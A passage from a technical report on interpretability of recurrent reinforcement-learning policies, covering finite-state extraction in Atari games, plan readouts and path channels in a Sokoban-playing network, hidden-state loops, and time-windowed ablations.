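The machines are less reliable evidence about the networks they came from. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) applied the same conversion but studied the machines before merging any states. Their Bowling machines had about 600 states, and at five of these the next state did depend on the screen. When they removed all but one branch at each of the five, the score stayed at 60. So this player did react to the screen, but its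 reactions didn't affect the score.

In Pong, one of the unmerged machines had no branches, which makes it a fixed sequence of moves, yet after merging it became a small machine that chooses its move from the screen. Both descriptions fit because the games were deterministic. If every game unfolds in the same way, each step has its own screen, and a player can choose the right move either by looking at the screen or by counting steps. The same ambiguity arose between the reading and counting networks in the maze.

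To find out which the network does, one would have to show it a screen at the wrong moment. Neither machine can be used for this test, because Koul and colleagues and Danesh and colleagues built them from what happened in ordinary runs. For the same reason, the machines can also miss rare events. The Breakout network scored 773, but the best machine extracted from it scored 423 because it no longer pressed fire after clearing the first board. A forked copy of the original network doesn't have this problem, although its response to a screen that couldn't occur at that moment in a real game would still need careful interpretation.

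Danesh and colleagues found no such redundancy in CartPole, where a player balances a pole on a cart. The pruned machine still needed two states at which the next step depended on the observation.

### A plan that improves while the picture stays the same

The clearest evidence that a network stores something comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million weights on levels with four boxes. Its three recurrent layers run three times for every move.

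They trained linear models to predict future moves from the hidden state. (Interpretability researchers also call such a model a probe, but this report calls it a readout to avoid confusion with the probes given to forked copies.) The best readout predicted which way a box would next move from each square of the board. It got more than 90% of box moves right 50 steps ahead.

A readout can be accurate even if the network never uses the information it picks up, so Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the hidden state. They made the smallest edit that changed the readout to a different direction, and the box then went that way in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures were directions that would have got the box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. A readout of the player's own moves was also fairly accurate, but using it to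 edit the state changed the move only 7.1% of the time.

The edits didn't always last. If they forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped, it usually found a better one and followed it. The network receives the whole board as input at every step, so it can use that to repair its plan. The preference network above would have kept the edited value until new rewards outweighed it.

Seeing the whole board also matters for the dispute about beliefs, because an ideal player then has nothing to find out and needs no memory. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network the same picture several times before its first move, the plan in its hidden state became longer and more accurate. Six such repeats raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. One can still say that the network applies a fixed rule to its history, because six identical pictures are a different history from one. But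 the repeats gave the network more time to compute and keep intermediate results in its hidden state, without changing any belief about the task.

The network even gains this time by itself. Early in a level it often walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step costs a small penalty. Several results suggest that these circles are not just mistakes:

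- At the start of a circle, the plan was worse than at the same point in other episodes. The readout's accuracy score was 51%, compared with 68%.
- The plan improved faster during circles, by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60.
- Six repeats of the first picture removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of repeated pictures, the network then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

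A one-step probe of this network would be correct but easy to misread. If a copy receives the current board at step 1 and moves left, the network would have moved left too, but the move may be the start of a circle and not part of any solution. Another copy that first receives the same board six times might move up, which shows the policy after more computation. An experimenter can therefore test whether a policy has settled by feeding copies the same input repeatedly and checking whether the action changes. This test would need more care in the bandit, because repeating the input also repeats the reward, which counts as new evidence.

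### Moves written on the board

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a second study of the same network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without any trained readout. They examined a part of the hidden state that consists of 96 grids, each with one number per square of the board, and labelled 59 of the grids as path channels. Each of the simplest path channels stands for a direction, and a high number on a square means that the network will push a box there in that direction.

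This is close to a literal stored policy, a table of positions with a move written in each. To test whether the network relies on it, the researchers erased what these 59 grids had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from a single picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of grids doesn't explain the difference. Editing the grids that represent box moves changed the player's action in 86.3% of cases.

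The table covers much less than an effective policy would, though. It has entries only for the paths the boxes will take on this level, not for every position a box could be in. It also has a time order. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, one set of grids holds the first box's move, and another holds the second box's move until the first box has passed. A probe before then would reveal only the first move.

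The rules for revising the paths are in the weights. Small patterns of weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers on the grid. The same patterns carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for another route. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This fits Duan and colleagues' proposal that the weights hold an algorithm and the activations hold its working state. The analysis covers one network in detail, and a simpler automatic version gave matching results on four others.

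Whether this amounts to search depends on the definition. In 2024 the team defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't do this. They found no sign that it computed a value for each plan. The later paper describes pieces of competing paths that grow and suppress one another, which is closer to search but still involves no list of complete plans with scores.

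None of this shows that Rabinowitz's LSTMs store their tables in a similar way. The Sokoban network has a grid of units that matches the board, and storing the results of its planning is useful because planning takes a lot of computation. In the bandit, going from counts to probabilities takes almost no computation, so storing the finished table would save little.

### States that go round in circles

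The 2026 study by Li and colleagues, discussed in the first section, found that the hidden state keeps moving even after the network has settled on a policy. This makes a stored policy harder to study. They let trained agents attempt the same maze or video game level repeatedly, carrying the hidden state over between attempts. Once an agent had adapted, its hidden state traced a closed loop once per attempt. This happened with three recurrent designs and two quite different training methods.

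To test how stable the loops were, they used a method similar to forking. They ran two copies of the agent and its environment side by side, slightly disturbed one, and measured the gap between them at every step. The average logarithm of the gap's growth factor per step is negative if the copies come back together. A value of −0.1, for instance, would mean that the gap shrinks by about 10% per step. The values were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for untrained networks, whose copies drifted apart.

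Agents that behaved similarly had loops of similar shape. This suggests that the loop a hidden state is on reflects what the agent has learned about the task, and that the position along the loop reflects how far the agent has got in its routine. If so, two hidden states on the same loop can be far apart even though the agent has learned nothing in between, so comparing hidden states directly would exaggerate how much the policy had changed. Probe tables could mislead in the same way unless the experimenter compares steps at the same point in the routine.

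The repetition comes partly from the task. Every attempt starts from the same place, so an agent whose behavior has settled receives nearly the same sequence of inputs each time. Li and colleagues explain the loops as the network's response to this repeating input. In Rabinowitz's bandit task, contexts appear in random order, so there is no reason to expect loops.

Timing also matters on a smaller scale. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, a 2026 ICML paper, switches off units for a short window of steps instead of a whole run, and estimates how strongly units influence one another at each point in the run. On artificial tasks with a known mechanism, the method identified the right units with high precision. In networks modelled on the brain's visual system, it found units that mattered only at particular times, which analyses of the weights or of average activity had missed.

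Switching off units in a forked copy could test whether the bandit network stores its policy as a table. The experimenter forks the network just after a reward in context 2, switches off a group of units in one copy for the next two steps, and gives both copies the same inputs from then on. Ten steps later, the experimenter probes both with all five contexts. If the reward's effect on context 2 is missing only when the units were off right after the reward, they help to write the preference. If switching them off at any later time also removes the effect, without changing the policy in the other four contexts, they probably store the preference.
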